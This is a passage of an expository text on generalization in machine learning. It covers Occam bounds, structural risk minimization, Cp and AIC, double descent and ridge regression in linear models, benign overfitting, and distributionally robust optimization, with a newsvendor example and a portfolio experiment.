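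A limit on the class is a blunt assumption, since it treats every classifier inside as equally plausible and rules out everything else. The union bound allows a finer one. Its derivation gave each of the N classifiers an equal share, δ/N, of the permitted probability of failure. Nothing requires equal shares. Give each classifier f a share w(f)δ, where the weights w(f) add up to at most 1, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each one separately. Since the only concern now is that a classifier may be worse than it looks, the one-sided version is enough, and it has no factor of 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

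R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln(1/w(f)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A convenient way to choose weights is to describe each classifier in a binary code. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the quantities 2^(−C), with C the length of each codeword in bits, add up to at most 1. To see why, flip a coin until the sequence of results spells a codeword. A given codeword of C bits comes up with probability 2^(−C), and the probabilities of different outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. This is Kraft's inequality. Taking w(f) = 2^(−C) gives the Occam bound:

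R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

In the running example, ten bits are enough to number the 1,000 classifiers, and each has a margin of 22.3 points on 100 examples. Suppose an engineer gives her favorite classifier a one-bit codeword and the others eleven-bit codewords. The favorite's margin falls to 13.6 points, while every other classifier's rises only to 23.0. A strong preference that turns out to be wrong therefore widens the margin only slightly, because the margin grows with the square root of the code length.

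The bound also holds for infinite classes, as long as every member has a finite description. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest the class of all predictors one can write in a programming language, where C is the length of the compressed program. For a program that compresses to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the margin is 53 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 5.3 with a million.

The name refers to Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simple explanations, but the proof does not rely on simplicity itself. It requires the code to be fixed before anyone looks at the data, just as Hoeffding's inequality requires a predictor fixed beforehand. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that one can always invent a language in which a favored hypothesis takes 3 bits and its rival 100,000, and another that reverses the order. Short descriptions help in practice only to the extent that the language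 suits the task.

### Structural risk minimization

The Occam bound suggests a different rule for training. ERM minimizes the first term on the right-hand side and ignores the second. Structural risk minimization (SRM) minimizes the sum. Suppose, for illustration, that three spam filters have the same training errors whatever the sample size, and that δ = 0.05. The last three columns give the guaranteed upper limit on the population risk:

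| Description length | Training error | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12% | 24.4% | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| 150 bits | 7% | 30.1% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| 20,000 bits | 0% | vacuous | 83% | 2.6% |

ERM would choose the longest filter in every column. SRM chooses the 40-bit filter with a thousand examples, the 150-bit filter with ten thousand, and the longest one only with ten million. When data are scarce, SRM incurs some approximation error to avoid a larger estimation error.

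The general form of SRM works with a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, … instead of single predictors. Each class has its own uniform-convergence margin εₖ(n, δ), and the designer gives it a weight wₖ, such as 6/(π²k²), so that all the weights add up to 1. Training then minimizes

R̂(f) + εₖ(n, wₖδ),

with k the index of the first class that contains f. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use polynomial classifiers on a line as their example. Those of degree k have a VC dimension of k + 1, but all degrees together have an infinite one, so no fixed sample size is enough for the whole collection. SRM can still learn it in a weaker sense, in which the number of examples needed depends on the degree of the polynomial one hopes to match. Compared with knowing the right degree in advance, the extra cost grows only with the logarithm of the degree. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, since an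 opponent can always pick a polynomial whose degree is too high for the sample at hand.

A loose margin can make SRM reject a good predictor. Suppose the 20,000-bit filter, trained on 10,000 messages, had a population risk of 3%. SRM would still reject it, because its risk is only guaranteed to be at most 83%, and would choose a filter with more than twice the error. An upper limit on risk can show that a simple predictor is safe, but a high limit does not show that a complicated predictor is bad. For large neural networks, these limits are usually vacuous.

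## Linear regression as parameters approach the number of examples

For linear regression with squared error, a short calculation gives the exact generalization gap rather than a bound. Suppose there are n examples and each label is y = xᵀβ + ε, a weighted sum of p < n input features plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares picks the coefficients β̂ that minimize the average squared error on the examples, so it is ERM for this loss.

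The n noise terms form a vector with an expected squared length of nσ². The predictions that a linear model can make on the n training inputs form a p-dimensional subspace, and least squares projects the labels onto it. The projection keeps the part of the noise that lies in the subspace, with an expected squared length of pσ², and leaves the other (n − p)σ² as residuals. Dividing by n gives an expected training error of σ²(1 − p/n).

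Now suppose new labels arrive for the same n inputs. The predictions are off by the noise that the fit absorbed, which comes to σ²p/n per example, and the new labels bring their own noise of σ². The expected error is σ²(1 + p/n), and the gap is

σ²(1 + p/n) − σ²(1 − p/n) = 2σ²p/n.

The absorbed noise lowers the training error and raises the error on new labels by the same amount, so the gap between them is twice that amount. With 100 examples and 10 features, the two errors are 0.90σ² and 1.10σ². Adding 30 useless features changes them to 0.60σ² and 1.40σ².

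Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give the general form of this gap as (2/n) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ)), which measures how closely each prediction follows its own training label. A memorizing predictor returns the training label, so each covariance is σ² and the gap is 2σ². For least squares, the gap is 2σ²p/n.

### Mallows's Cp and AIC

Since the size of the gap is known, one can add it back to the training error. Mallows's Cp, a criterion from 1973, does this:

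Cp = RSS/n + 2σ²p/n,

where RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. Cp is an unbiased estimate of the error on new labels at the same inputs. This is true even when the real relationship is not linear, because the misfit adds equally to both errors.

Akaike's information criterion (AIC), also from 1973, extends the idea to models fitted by maximum likelihood. AIC is minus twice the log-likelihood plus 2 for each parameter. With normally distributed noise of known variance, AIC equals RSS/σ² + 2p plus a constant, so AIC and Cp rank models identically.

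Under either criterion, a new feature has to lower the RSS by more than 2σ² to be worth including. A useless feature lowers it by σ² on average, and by more than 2σ² about 16% of the time. The correction assumes that the analyst chose the features without looking at the labels. An analyst who tries 100 useless, uncorrelated features and keeps the best one will typically see the RSS fall by about 7σ², and the feature will then pass both criteria. This is the same selection effect as with the coin-flipping classifiers.

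### New inputs as well as new labels

The intended distribution supplies new inputs too, and they make the error larger. If the inputs are Gaussian, the expected excess risk of least squares is σ²p/(n − p − 1), whatever the correlations between the features. For n = 100, in units of σ²:

| Parameters p | Training error | New labels, same inputs | New inputs | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
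| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

With 10 parameters, it hardly matters whether the inputs are new. With 90, Cp gives about 1.9σ², but the true error on new inputs is 11σ², because a sample of 100 inputs in 90 dimensions hardly varies in some directions. Let s² be the sum, over the examples, of the squared input component along a given direction. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the average s² is 100, but the smallest is only about 0.3. Least squares estimates the coefficient along each direction with variance σ²/s², so the direction with the smallest s² alone contributes more than 3σ² to the excess risk. The error in that coefficient has little effect on predictions at the training inputs, which barely extend in that direction, but it matters for new inputs, which do.

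Rosset and Tibshirani extend Cp to new inputs by adding the missing term, which for Gaussian inputs is (σ²p/n)(p + 1)/(n − p − 1). The extended criterion requires σ², and estimating σ² from the same residuals makes the criterion's variance about 16 times as large at p = n/2. The term depends on the shape of the input distribution. In their simulations with 100 examples and 50 features, the Gaussian formula was very accurate for uniformly distributed features but clearly too low for heavy-tailed ones.

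### More parameters than examples

As p approaches n, the excess risk grows without limit. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) shows that the expected excess risk is infinite when p is n − 1, n or n + 1. Once p reaches n, least squares can fit every label exactly, and when p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors do so. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest ‖β̂‖². Gradient descent reaches this same solution if it starts from zero, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

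The excess risk now has two parts. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, meaning uncorrelated features that all have variance 1, and p of at least n + 2, the expected values are

variance: σ²n/(p − n − 1)

squared bias: ‖β‖²(1 − n/p).

The bias arises because the minimum-norm solution is a linear combination of the n training inputs, so it lies in an n-dimensional subspace and misses any part of β outside it. A random n-dimensional subspace captures a fraction n/p of the squared length of β on average. The variance falls as p grows because the fit can spread the label noise over more and smaller coefficients, whose effects on a new input mostly cancel.

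When n = 100, p = 200 and ‖β‖² = 5σ², the bias is 2.5σ² and the variance is (100/99)σ², or about 1.01σ², so the excess risk is 3.51σ². At p = 110, the bias is only 0.45σ² but the variance is 11.1σ². The excess risk falls by more than two thirds between 110 and 200 parameters, although the training error is zero at both. Researchers call this second fall in the error double descent. In this example it ends at about p = 181, after which the growing bias slowly raises the excess risk towards 5σ², the excess risk of a predictor that always predicts zero.

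These figures compare different problems, since each p comes with its own β. Belkin and colleagues also analyze a single problem with 100 relevant features, 40 examples, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, in which the learner uses a random selection of p features. By their formula, the excess risk is 1.00 with no features, 1.68 with 20, 25.7 with 38, 1.53 with 60 and 0.63 with all 100, so the largest model does best. But if the jth squared coefficient is proportional to 1/j² and the learner knows the order of importance, the 14 most important features give an excess risk of 0.08, about an eighth of what all 100 give. Overparameterization (using more parameters than examples) helps in this problem because the learner does not know which features to leave out.

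The peak also means that more data can make the predictor worse. With 100 isotropic features and ‖β‖² = 5σ², the minimum-norm solution has an excess risk of 3.5σ² when fit to 50 examples and 10.5σ² when fit to 90.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients and minimizes

‖y − Xβ̂‖² + λ‖β̂‖²,

where the rows of X are the training inputs. (The same kind of penalty is familiar in neural-network training as weight decay.) Along a direction with sum of squares s², ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s²/(s² + λ). It hardly changes directions in which the inputs vary a lot and shrinks the others almost to zero. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, derive what each direction adds to the expected excess risk for isotropic Gaussian inputs:

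(‖β‖²/p) · λ²/(s² + λ)² + σ² · s²/(s² + λ)².

As λ grows, the squared bias on the left increases and the variance on the right decreases. Their sum over all directions is smallest at λ = pσ²/‖β‖², where each direction contributes σ²/(s² + λ). With p = 90 and ‖β‖² = 5σ², the best penalty is 18. The direction with s² = 0.3 then adds 0.055σ² instead of more than 3σ². No direction can add more than σ²/λ = ‖β‖²/p, so the total never exceeds ‖β‖² and the peak disappears.

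The next table gives excess risks in units of σ² for n = 100 and ‖β‖² = 5σ². The ridge figures come from the large-sample formula of Hastie and colleagues.

| Parameters p | Bias without penalty | Variance without penalty | Total without penalty | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 1.79 |
| 110 | 0.45 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 1.98 |
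| 200 | 2.50 | 1.01 | 3.51 | 3.11 |
| 1,000 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that with isotropic Gaussian inputs and the best penalty, more examples never increase the expected risk, at any n and p. The best penalty does not depend on n, and an additional example cannot reduce s² in any of the ordered directions, so each contribution σ²/(s² + λ) stays the same or falls. They prove a similar result for larger models that use random projections of the inputs. They also construct a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and noise whose size depends on the input, so the guarantee is not universal. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) reports that the peak also vanishes in regression on random nonlinear features when the penalty is optimal.

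Ridge cannot make up for a severe lack of data. In the last row of the table, its risk is only about 8% lower than that of always predicting zero. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (2025) confirms that with isotropic inputs ridge achieves nothing useful when n is far below p, and proves that it performs worse than simple networks that learn their own features.

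### Choosing the penalty by cross-validation

The formula for the best λ contains σ² and ‖β‖², which are unknown in practice, but cross-validation estimates the population risk directly from the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each example's label from a model fitted to the other n − 1 examples. One then averages the squared errors for each penalty in a range and chooses the penalty with the lowest average.

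Leave-one-out cross-validation needs only one fit for least squares and ridge, because the error on a left-out example equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢᵢ, where hᵢᵢ is the amount by which the fitted value at xᵢ moves when yᵢ rises by 1. Generalized cross-validation replaces every hᵢᵢ with the average, which is p/n for least squares, so the least-squares estimate is the training error divided by (1 − p/n)². In the case with 100 examples and 50 parameters, this turns the expected training error of 0.50σ² into 2.00σ², close to the true expected test error of 2.02σ².

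Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic features, ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty has the same risk as ridge regression with the best penalty as n and p grow in proportion. They also derive a shortcut for computing the cross-validation error that works at zero penalty when p is above n. This is useful because all the residuals are then zero, so the training error contains no information about the population risk.

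Cross-validation may also select a penalty close to zero. Hastie and colleagues found that such a penalty is best in a model where a great many features are noisy measurements of a few underlying variables. The independent noise in the features has nearly the same effect on the fit as a ridge penalty, so an explicit penalty adds nothing. Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023), in *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift for Linear Denoisers*, likewise treat input noise as an implicit regularizer. They find double descent in their setting even when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

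### When fitting the noise does little harm

A predictor that interpolates noisy labels has fitted all of the noise, but it can still be close to the best possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution behaves this way. Their answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is distributed over directions. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be these variances, the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, and define two effective ranks of what remains after the k largest:

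r(k) = (Σ_{i>k} μᵢ)/μ_{k+1}

R(k) = (Σ_{i>k} μᵢ)²/(Σ_{i>k} μᵢ²).

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a constant times n. Then, up to constant factors, label noise adds

σ²(k\*/n + n/R(k\*))

to the excess risk. Overfitting is benign if k\*/n, n/R(k\*) and r(0)/n all go to zero as n grows. In words, there have to be few important directions compared with the number of examples, and very many unimportant ones among which the fit can spread the noise. The condition on r(0) limits the total variance of the inputs relative to the largest μ, so that the fit does not distort the signal too much.

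Suppose there are 100 training examples, and the features have variance 1 in five directions and 0.0005 in 10,000 others. Suppose also that β lies in the five strong directions, with ‖β‖² = 5σ². The weak directions act much like a ridge penalty of 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5, which shrinks the useful coefficients by about 5%. By the formulas of Hastie and colleagues, the minimum-norm solution has a variance of about 0.057σ² and a bias of about 0.013σ², for an excess risk of about 0.07σ², even though it fits every noisy label exactly. Least squares on the five useful features alone would have an excess risk of 0.053σ².

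As in the betting game, a predictor can have a large generalization gap and a small excess risk. The interpolating predictor has zero training error and a population risk of 1.07σ², so its gap is 1.07σ² but its excess risk is only 0.07σ². Ordinary least squares with 10 features has a smaller gap, 0.21σ², but a larger excess risk, 0.11σ². Most of the interpolator's gap is the unavoidable noise σ² in new labels, which is missing from its training error. A predictor can also have a small gap and a large excess risk. One that always predicts zero has an expected gap of zero, and its excess risk here is 5σ².

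The gap can also measure a model's complexity. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) defines a model's complexity as the number of features at which ordinary least squares would have the same gap on new inputs. This number ranges from 0 to n − 1, however many parameters the model has. The interpolator in the example has 10,005 parameters and a complexity of about 40.

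Overfitting is not benign if any of the conditions fails. With isotropic inputs, r(0) equals p, which is larger than n, and the table above shows the resulting bias. If the variances fall off as 1/k², r(k) is only about k + 1, so k\* is of the same order as n or larger, and the excess risk stays above a fixed fraction of σ² however large n is. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions with variances k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), where α and β here are decay rates, Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. In finite dimensions, overfitting is benign for a much wider range of distributions. Even if the main variances fall off exponentially, adding a little equal variance in every direction makes overfitting benign, provided that the number of dimensions grows faster than n and that the added variance, summed over all directions, is small compared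 with n but not exponentially small.

These results describe the average or typical sample, but some samples are much worse. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) studies the heavy tails of the risk. Without a penalty, a single very small eigenvalue in the matrix of training inputs is enough to raise the error substantially, while a ridge penalty limits the increase. With 102 isotropic features and 100 examples, the variance term averages 100σ², but the variance of that term across samples is infinite. Choosing a different interpolator would not solve this, because fitting the labels exactly determines the part of the coefficient error that lies in the span of the training inputs. All exact linear interpolators therefore share a lower bound on their risk. For isotropic inputs with p = 200, none can have an expected excess risk below 1.01σ².

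It is less clear how much of this applies to other models. Bartlett and colleagues assume inputs built from independent components, an assumption that fails even for very wide neural networks that are almost linear in their parameters, and they left deep networks as an open problem. Even for linear models, covariance alone does not determine whether overfitting is benign. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) considers interpolators that minimize other norms, such as the sum of the absolute coefficients, and finds that whether overfitting is benign can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs. A result for Gaussian data may therefore not hold for real data.

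## Ordering stock from a short record of demand

Ridge regression protects against an unlucky sample by shrinking coefficients. Another approach treats the difference between P̂ and P as if the distribution might have shifted, and looks for a decision that does acceptably under every distribution near P̂. Much of this theory comes from operations research, where a common example is the newsvendor problem. A seller orders x newspapers each morning before she knows the day's demand D. A shortage costs her 9 per copy and a surplus costs 1, so her loss is

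ℓ(x, D) = 9 max(D − x, 0) + max(x − D, 0).

Let F(x) be the probability that demand is at most x. Ordering one more copy beyond x costs her 1 if demand is at most x and saves her 9 otherwise. The extra copy is worthwhile as long as 9(1 − F(x)) exceeds F(x), so the best order is the 0.9 quantile, the smallest x at which F(x) reaches 0.9.

The seller does not know F, but she has a record of 50 days. ERM, which operations researchers call sample average approximation, orders the 0.9 quantile of the record, which is the 45th smallest demand. (The 46th would do equally well on the record, because each extra copy costs 1 on 45 days and saves 9 on the other five.)

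Suppose demand is in fact uniform between 0 and 100 copies. The best order is then 90, with an expected loss of 45 a day. The ERM order averages 88.2 copies, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Its average loss is 44.12 on the record and 46.15 on new days, so the expected generalization gap is about 2.0 and the expected excess risk is 1.15.

### How well 50 days determine a quantile

The empirical distribution function F̂(x) is the share of recorded days with demand of at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits its error at every x simultaneously. In the two-sided form that *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses for confidence bands, it reads

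Pr(sup over x of |F̂(x) − F(x)| > Δ) ≤ δ, where Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

This margin is the same as Hoeffding's for a single threshold fixed in advance, but it covers infinitely many thresholds. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about an eighth of the margin from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's general bound. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a version with a worse constant in 1956, and Massart found the best constant in 1990, as Reeve (2024) recounts in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*.

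For 50 days and 95% confidence, Δ is 0.19. At the true 0.9 quantile, F̂ could therefore be as low as 0.71, so the best order is at least the 36th smallest demand on record. The band gives no upper limit on the order, because its lower edge is only 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 even at the largest recorded demand. The true 0.9 quantile might therefore lie above every demand the seller has seen. She would need 185 days of data to get an upper limit.

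The band is wide partly because it covers all quantiles. If demand is continuous, a binomial calculation shows that the 0.9 quantile alone lies between the 41st smallest and the largest recorded demand with 97% probability. Reeve also proves a local version of the inequality, whose margin near the 0.9 quantile approaches 60% of the full one as n grows. But some of the uncertainty comes from the short record itself. In 95% of samples, the ERM order meets demand on between 78% and 95% of days.

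### What the wrong order costs

With uniform demand, ERM's average loss is only 2.6% above the minimum. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, worked out the largest this percentage can be across all demand distributions. They proved that the worst case has two possible levels of demand, so it can be found by searching over a single probability.

For a 50-day record, their formula gives a worst case of 13%. This occurs when one customer wants a fixed number of newspapers on 14.3% of days and nobody wants any on the rest. The seller should order the full number because 14.3% is more than 10%. But in 26% of 50-day samples, the customer appears on five days or fewer, so the ERM order is zero.

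More data can make the worst case worse. By the same formula, it is 21% with 15 days and 29% with 19. The reason is that ERM always orders one of the recorded demands. With 19 days it orders the 18th smallest, which is the 0.947 quantile of the record instead of the 0.9 quantile. Besbes and Mouchtaki show that a weighted average of two neighboring recorded demands, with suitably chosen weights, has the lowest possible worst case. The table gives the number of days that each method needs to keep the expected loss within a given percentage of the minimum:

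| Permitted excess | ERM, best earlier bound | ERM, exact | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,088 | 21 | 14 |
| 10% | 29,762 | 71 | 50 |
| 5% | more than 100,000 | 210 | 161 |

The earlier bound was correct, but it overstated the amount of data needed by a factor of several hundred. With long records, the best rule has little advantage over ERM, because the worst-case excess of both shrinks as 1/√n with the same constant. *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems* (Lyu, 2024) shows that ERM also achieves the best possible rate under more general convexity conditions.

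### Guarding against every nearby distribution

With an ambiguity set U of distributions near P̂, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) solves

min over x of sup over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(x, D)].

If U contains P, the true expected loss of every order is at most its worst-case loss over U. This includes the chosen order, so the optimizer's curse cannot make its worst-case loss lower than its true expected loss.

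The results depend heavily on which distributions count as near. The DKW band, a natural choice for U, includes distributions in which demand is arbitrarily large on 19% of days, so every order has an infinite worst-case loss unless demand has a known maximum.

A common alternative uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P̂‖Q) = Σ P̂(d) ln(P̂(d)/Q(d)),

where the sum runs over the recorded demands d. It is large if Q makes the record much less likely than P̂ does. The ambiguity set contains every Q with a divergence of at most r. For example, demand exceeded the ERM order on 10% of the 50 days. In the distributions of the KL set with r = 0.06, this share ranges from 2.7% to 23%. These distributions can also put up to 5.8% of their probability on demands that are not on record, so a known maximum is again necessary. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*,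 report that the KL set guards efficiently against sampling error, because the probability of underestimating the true loss falls exponentially with n.

### A penalty on variance

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that a small ambiguity set of this kind amounts to a penalty on the variance of the loss. They use the chi-square divergence, which allows changes in the weights of the recorded days but no new values. Let zᵢ be the loss on day i for a given order, with mean z̄ and variance s², and let the weights pᵢ satisfy

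½ Σᵢ (npᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ.

The largest weighted mean follows in three steps.

1. Write pᵢ = 1/n + uᵢ. The uᵢ add up to zero, so the weighted mean is z̄ + Σᵢ uᵢ(zᵢ − z̄).
2. The constraint says that Σᵢ uᵢ² is at most 2ρ/n². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the added sum is then at most √(2ρ/n²) · √(ns²), which equals √(2ρs²/n).
3. The sum reaches this limit when each uᵢ is proportional to zᵢ − z̄, provided that no weight becomes negative.

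The worst-case loss is therefore

z̄ + √(2ρs²/n).

If some weight would become negative, this formula gives a value that is slightly too high. For bounded losses with positive variance, it is exact with high probability once n is large enough. A KL set with r = ρ/n has the same expansion to leading order.

Since √(s²/n) is the standard error of the mean loss, the penalty is √(2ρ) standard errors. With uniform demand and an order of 90, the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 90, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 26. For 50 days and ρ = 3, the costliest days get 1.6 times their usual weight and the cheapest 0.4 times, which raises the mean loss to 54. The order would hardly change, because an order of 90 also minimizes the variance of the losses.

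The penalty can change the decision when the options differ in variance. Suppose one ordering policy has an average loss of 40 over the 50 days with a standard deviation of 60, and another has an average of 42 with a standard deviation of 10. ERM picks the first, but its advantage of 2 is small compared with the standard error of its average, which is 8.5. With ρ = 3, the penalized losses are 60.8 and 45.5, so the robust method picks the second. If the averages and standard deviations stayed the same, the robust method would switch to the first policy after 3,750 days.

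One could add the variance penalty to the empirical risk directly, but the sum is generally not convex, so it can have local minima in which an optimizer gets stuck. The worst-case form is convex whenever the loss is. Duchi and Namkoong prove that with high probability the population risk of their solution is at most the smallest value of

R(f) + 2√(2ρ Var(ℓ)/n)

over the class, plus a term of order ρ/n. If some predictor has both low risk and low variance, the excess risk can fall much faster than 1/√n. They construct a problem in which it falls as (log n)/n for their method and as 1/√n for ERM. In their classification experiments, the method did better than ERM on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones. It can also do worse overall. In classical estimation problems with a correctly specified model, ERM is already asymptotically optimal, and the penalty only adds bias.

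### A penalty on steepness

A Wasserstein ambiguity set contains the distributions reachable from P̂ by moving the data points an average distance of at most r. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, the mean loss can rise by at most Lr. Minimizing the worst mean loss over this set therefore penalizes predictors whose loss is steep, which is known as Lipschitz regularization. In linear regression with the absolute loss |βᵀx − y|, moving the inputs by an average distance r can raise the mean loss by r‖β‖, so the method penalizes large coefficients, much as ridge regression does.

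In the newsvendor problem, the loss rises by 9 for each additional copy of unmet demand, whatever the order. If demand has no upper limit, the worst-case loss of every order is its empirical loss plus 9r. Adding the same amount to every order's loss doesn't change which order has the lowest loss, so the Wasserstein method chooses the same order as ERM, as Besbes and Mouchtaki note. It only gives the seller a more cautious estimate of her costs.

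### How large a ball has to be to contain the source

Choosing r large enough for the ball to contain P with high probability can be very conservative, even in one dimension. For 50 days of uniform demand, the average Wasserstein distance between P̂ and P is about 4.4 copies. A ball of that radius adds 40 to the estimated loss of every order, although ERM underestimates the loss by only 2 on average.

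In d > 2 dimensions, the distance shrinks only as n^(−1/d). If the seller stocked ten products and treated each day's demand as a point in ten dimensions, halving the distance would take 1,024 times as many days. The points have to fill the whole space before P̂ is close to P, and a grid with only ten levels per product has ten billion cells.

But the seller only needs P̂ to give accurate estimates of the expected losses from her possible orders. If the ten products have separate costs, her expected loss depends only on ten one-dimensional demand distributions, and she can estimate each from the record with an error of order 1/√n. Correlations between the products affect the Wasserstein distance but not her expected loss. Uniform convergence likewise compares P̂ and P only on the losses in the class. If demand is continuous, the KL set never contains P, because P gives zero probability to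 each recorded value and KL(P̂‖P) is therefore infinite, but the guarantee on the estimated loss still holds.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several results that use this idea for Wasserstein sets. For linear models, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues showed in 2019 that a radius of order 1/√n is enough. In the same year, Blanchet and colleagues required only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best parameters as P. In 2023, Gao used a form of Rademacher complexity to obtain finite-sample guarantees that avoid the dimension-dependent rate.

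Li, Mao and colleagues themselves bound the excess risk on a target distribution that may differ from the source. Their bound for DRO has three parts:

- the distance from the target to the nearest distribution within r of the source, multiplied by L
- a cost of robustness, which grows with r
- a remainder that does not depend on r and includes a sampling error of order 1/√n.

If the target and source are the same, the first part is zero for every r, and the bound is lowest at r = 0. The bound therefore gives no reason to use a Wasserstein ball to guard against sampling error, although an upper bound cannot show that doing so never helps. If the target and source differ, a larger radius can reduce the first part by more than it increases the second.

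Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a target loss τ, set for example 10% above the lowest empirical loss. It then looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ + k · W(Q, P̂)

for every distribution Q, where W is the Wasserstein distance. The number k, called the fragility, limits how fast the expected loss can rise above the target as the distribution moves away from the data. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, prove that the smallest achievable k never exceeds L. In their experiments, the method consistently beat ERM when samples were small or the distribution shifted, and its results depended less on the choice of setting than those of DRO. Their guarantees still contained the n^(−1/d) rate, which the 2026 paper removes for data in a bounded region. The method does not help the newspaper seller if demand has no upper limit,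 because every order that meets the target then has the same fragility of 9.

### Sampling error, noise and corrupted records

A ball around P̂ may also have to cover faults in the data. Bennouna and Van Parys distinguish three sources of overfitting:

- Statistical error arises because the sample is finite. For a fixed decision, it shrinks as √(variance/n).
- Noise is a small error in each measurement. If the seller's records are always five copies too low, her order will be about five copies too low however many days she records.
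- Misspecification means that a small fraction of the data is entirely wrong. If one entry in 25 is a typing error that shows an enormous demand, ERM on an unlimited record will meet demand on 93.75% of days instead of 90%.

More data therefore removes only the first of these errors. An ambiguity set that protects against one error may not protect against another. The KL set mainly changes how often each recorded value occurs. If every record is a few copies too low, the true distribution puts its probability on other values, and its divergence from P̂ can be infinite however small the error. A Wasserstein set allows the values to move, so it covers this noise, but it may have to be very large to cover sampling error as well. Bennouna and Van Parys also cite evidence from deep learning that adversarial training, which guards against small changes to each input, overfits more than ERM.

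They classify ridge regularization as protection against noisy inputs and say that it does not guard against statistical error. They are right in that a penalty derived from input noise carries no guarantee against an unlucky sample. But a ridge penalty can reduce the error due to a finite sample, as it did in the regression examples, where the inputs had no measurement error.

Their own method covers all three sources. It first replaces each recorded loss with the highest loss that noise of a given size could have hidden. It then takes the fraction α of the data with the lowest losses and replaces it with the worst possible outcome. Finally, it takes the worst case over a KL set around the result. They prove that the probability of underestimating the true loss of any decision is at most exp(−rn + O(1)), and that the O(1) term does not depend on how many decisions are available. In the finite-sample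 version, however, this term contains the number of small balls needed to cover the space of possible data, which grows exponentially with the dimension, so the guarantee may require an enormous sample in high dimensions.

Bennouna and Van Parys tested the method on portfolios of 100 stocks from the S&P 500. In each of ten trials, they fitted five methods to 90 trading days of data, where each data point was a stock's return over the preceding 30 trading days, and tested the portfolios on the next 60 trading days. Each method could choose among 2,000 settings. It tried them on the first 80% of the training days and kept the one with the highest return on the other 20%. The averages over the ten trials were:

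| Method | Return | Average of the worst 20% of returns | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined method | +0.95% | −11.66% | 10.41% |
| Mean and tail risk | +0.15% | −11.53% | 9.53% |
| Wasserstein DRO | −0.08% | −11.26% | 9.25% |
| Mean and variance (Markowitz) | −0.77% | −12.57% | 9.56% |
| KL DRO | −1.09% | −14.02% | 10.40% |

The combined method had the highest return, while Wasserstein DRO had the lowest risk on both measures. Bennouna and Van Parys conclude that the combined method offers a better overall balance of risk and return, but the evidence for this is weak. The trials start 30 trading days apart, so consecutive test periods share half their days. The ten together cover about 330 trading days, enough for only 11 separate 30-day returns. With a standard deviation of about 10%, each method's average return has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, several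 times the difference between the first two rows. The differences between methods are probably less noisy, because the methods faced the same market, but the table gives no standard errors for them.

Another experiment plotted the risk and return of all 2,000 settings of each method on a single test period and compared the best trade-offs. The combined method did best there too. But picking the best of 2,000 settings by their test results favors the method with the most varied settings, since it is more likely to have one that does well by luck. The combined method may have this advantage because it has three adjustable parameters and includes KL DRO as a special case. The ten trials avoid this problem by choosing the settings before the test period.

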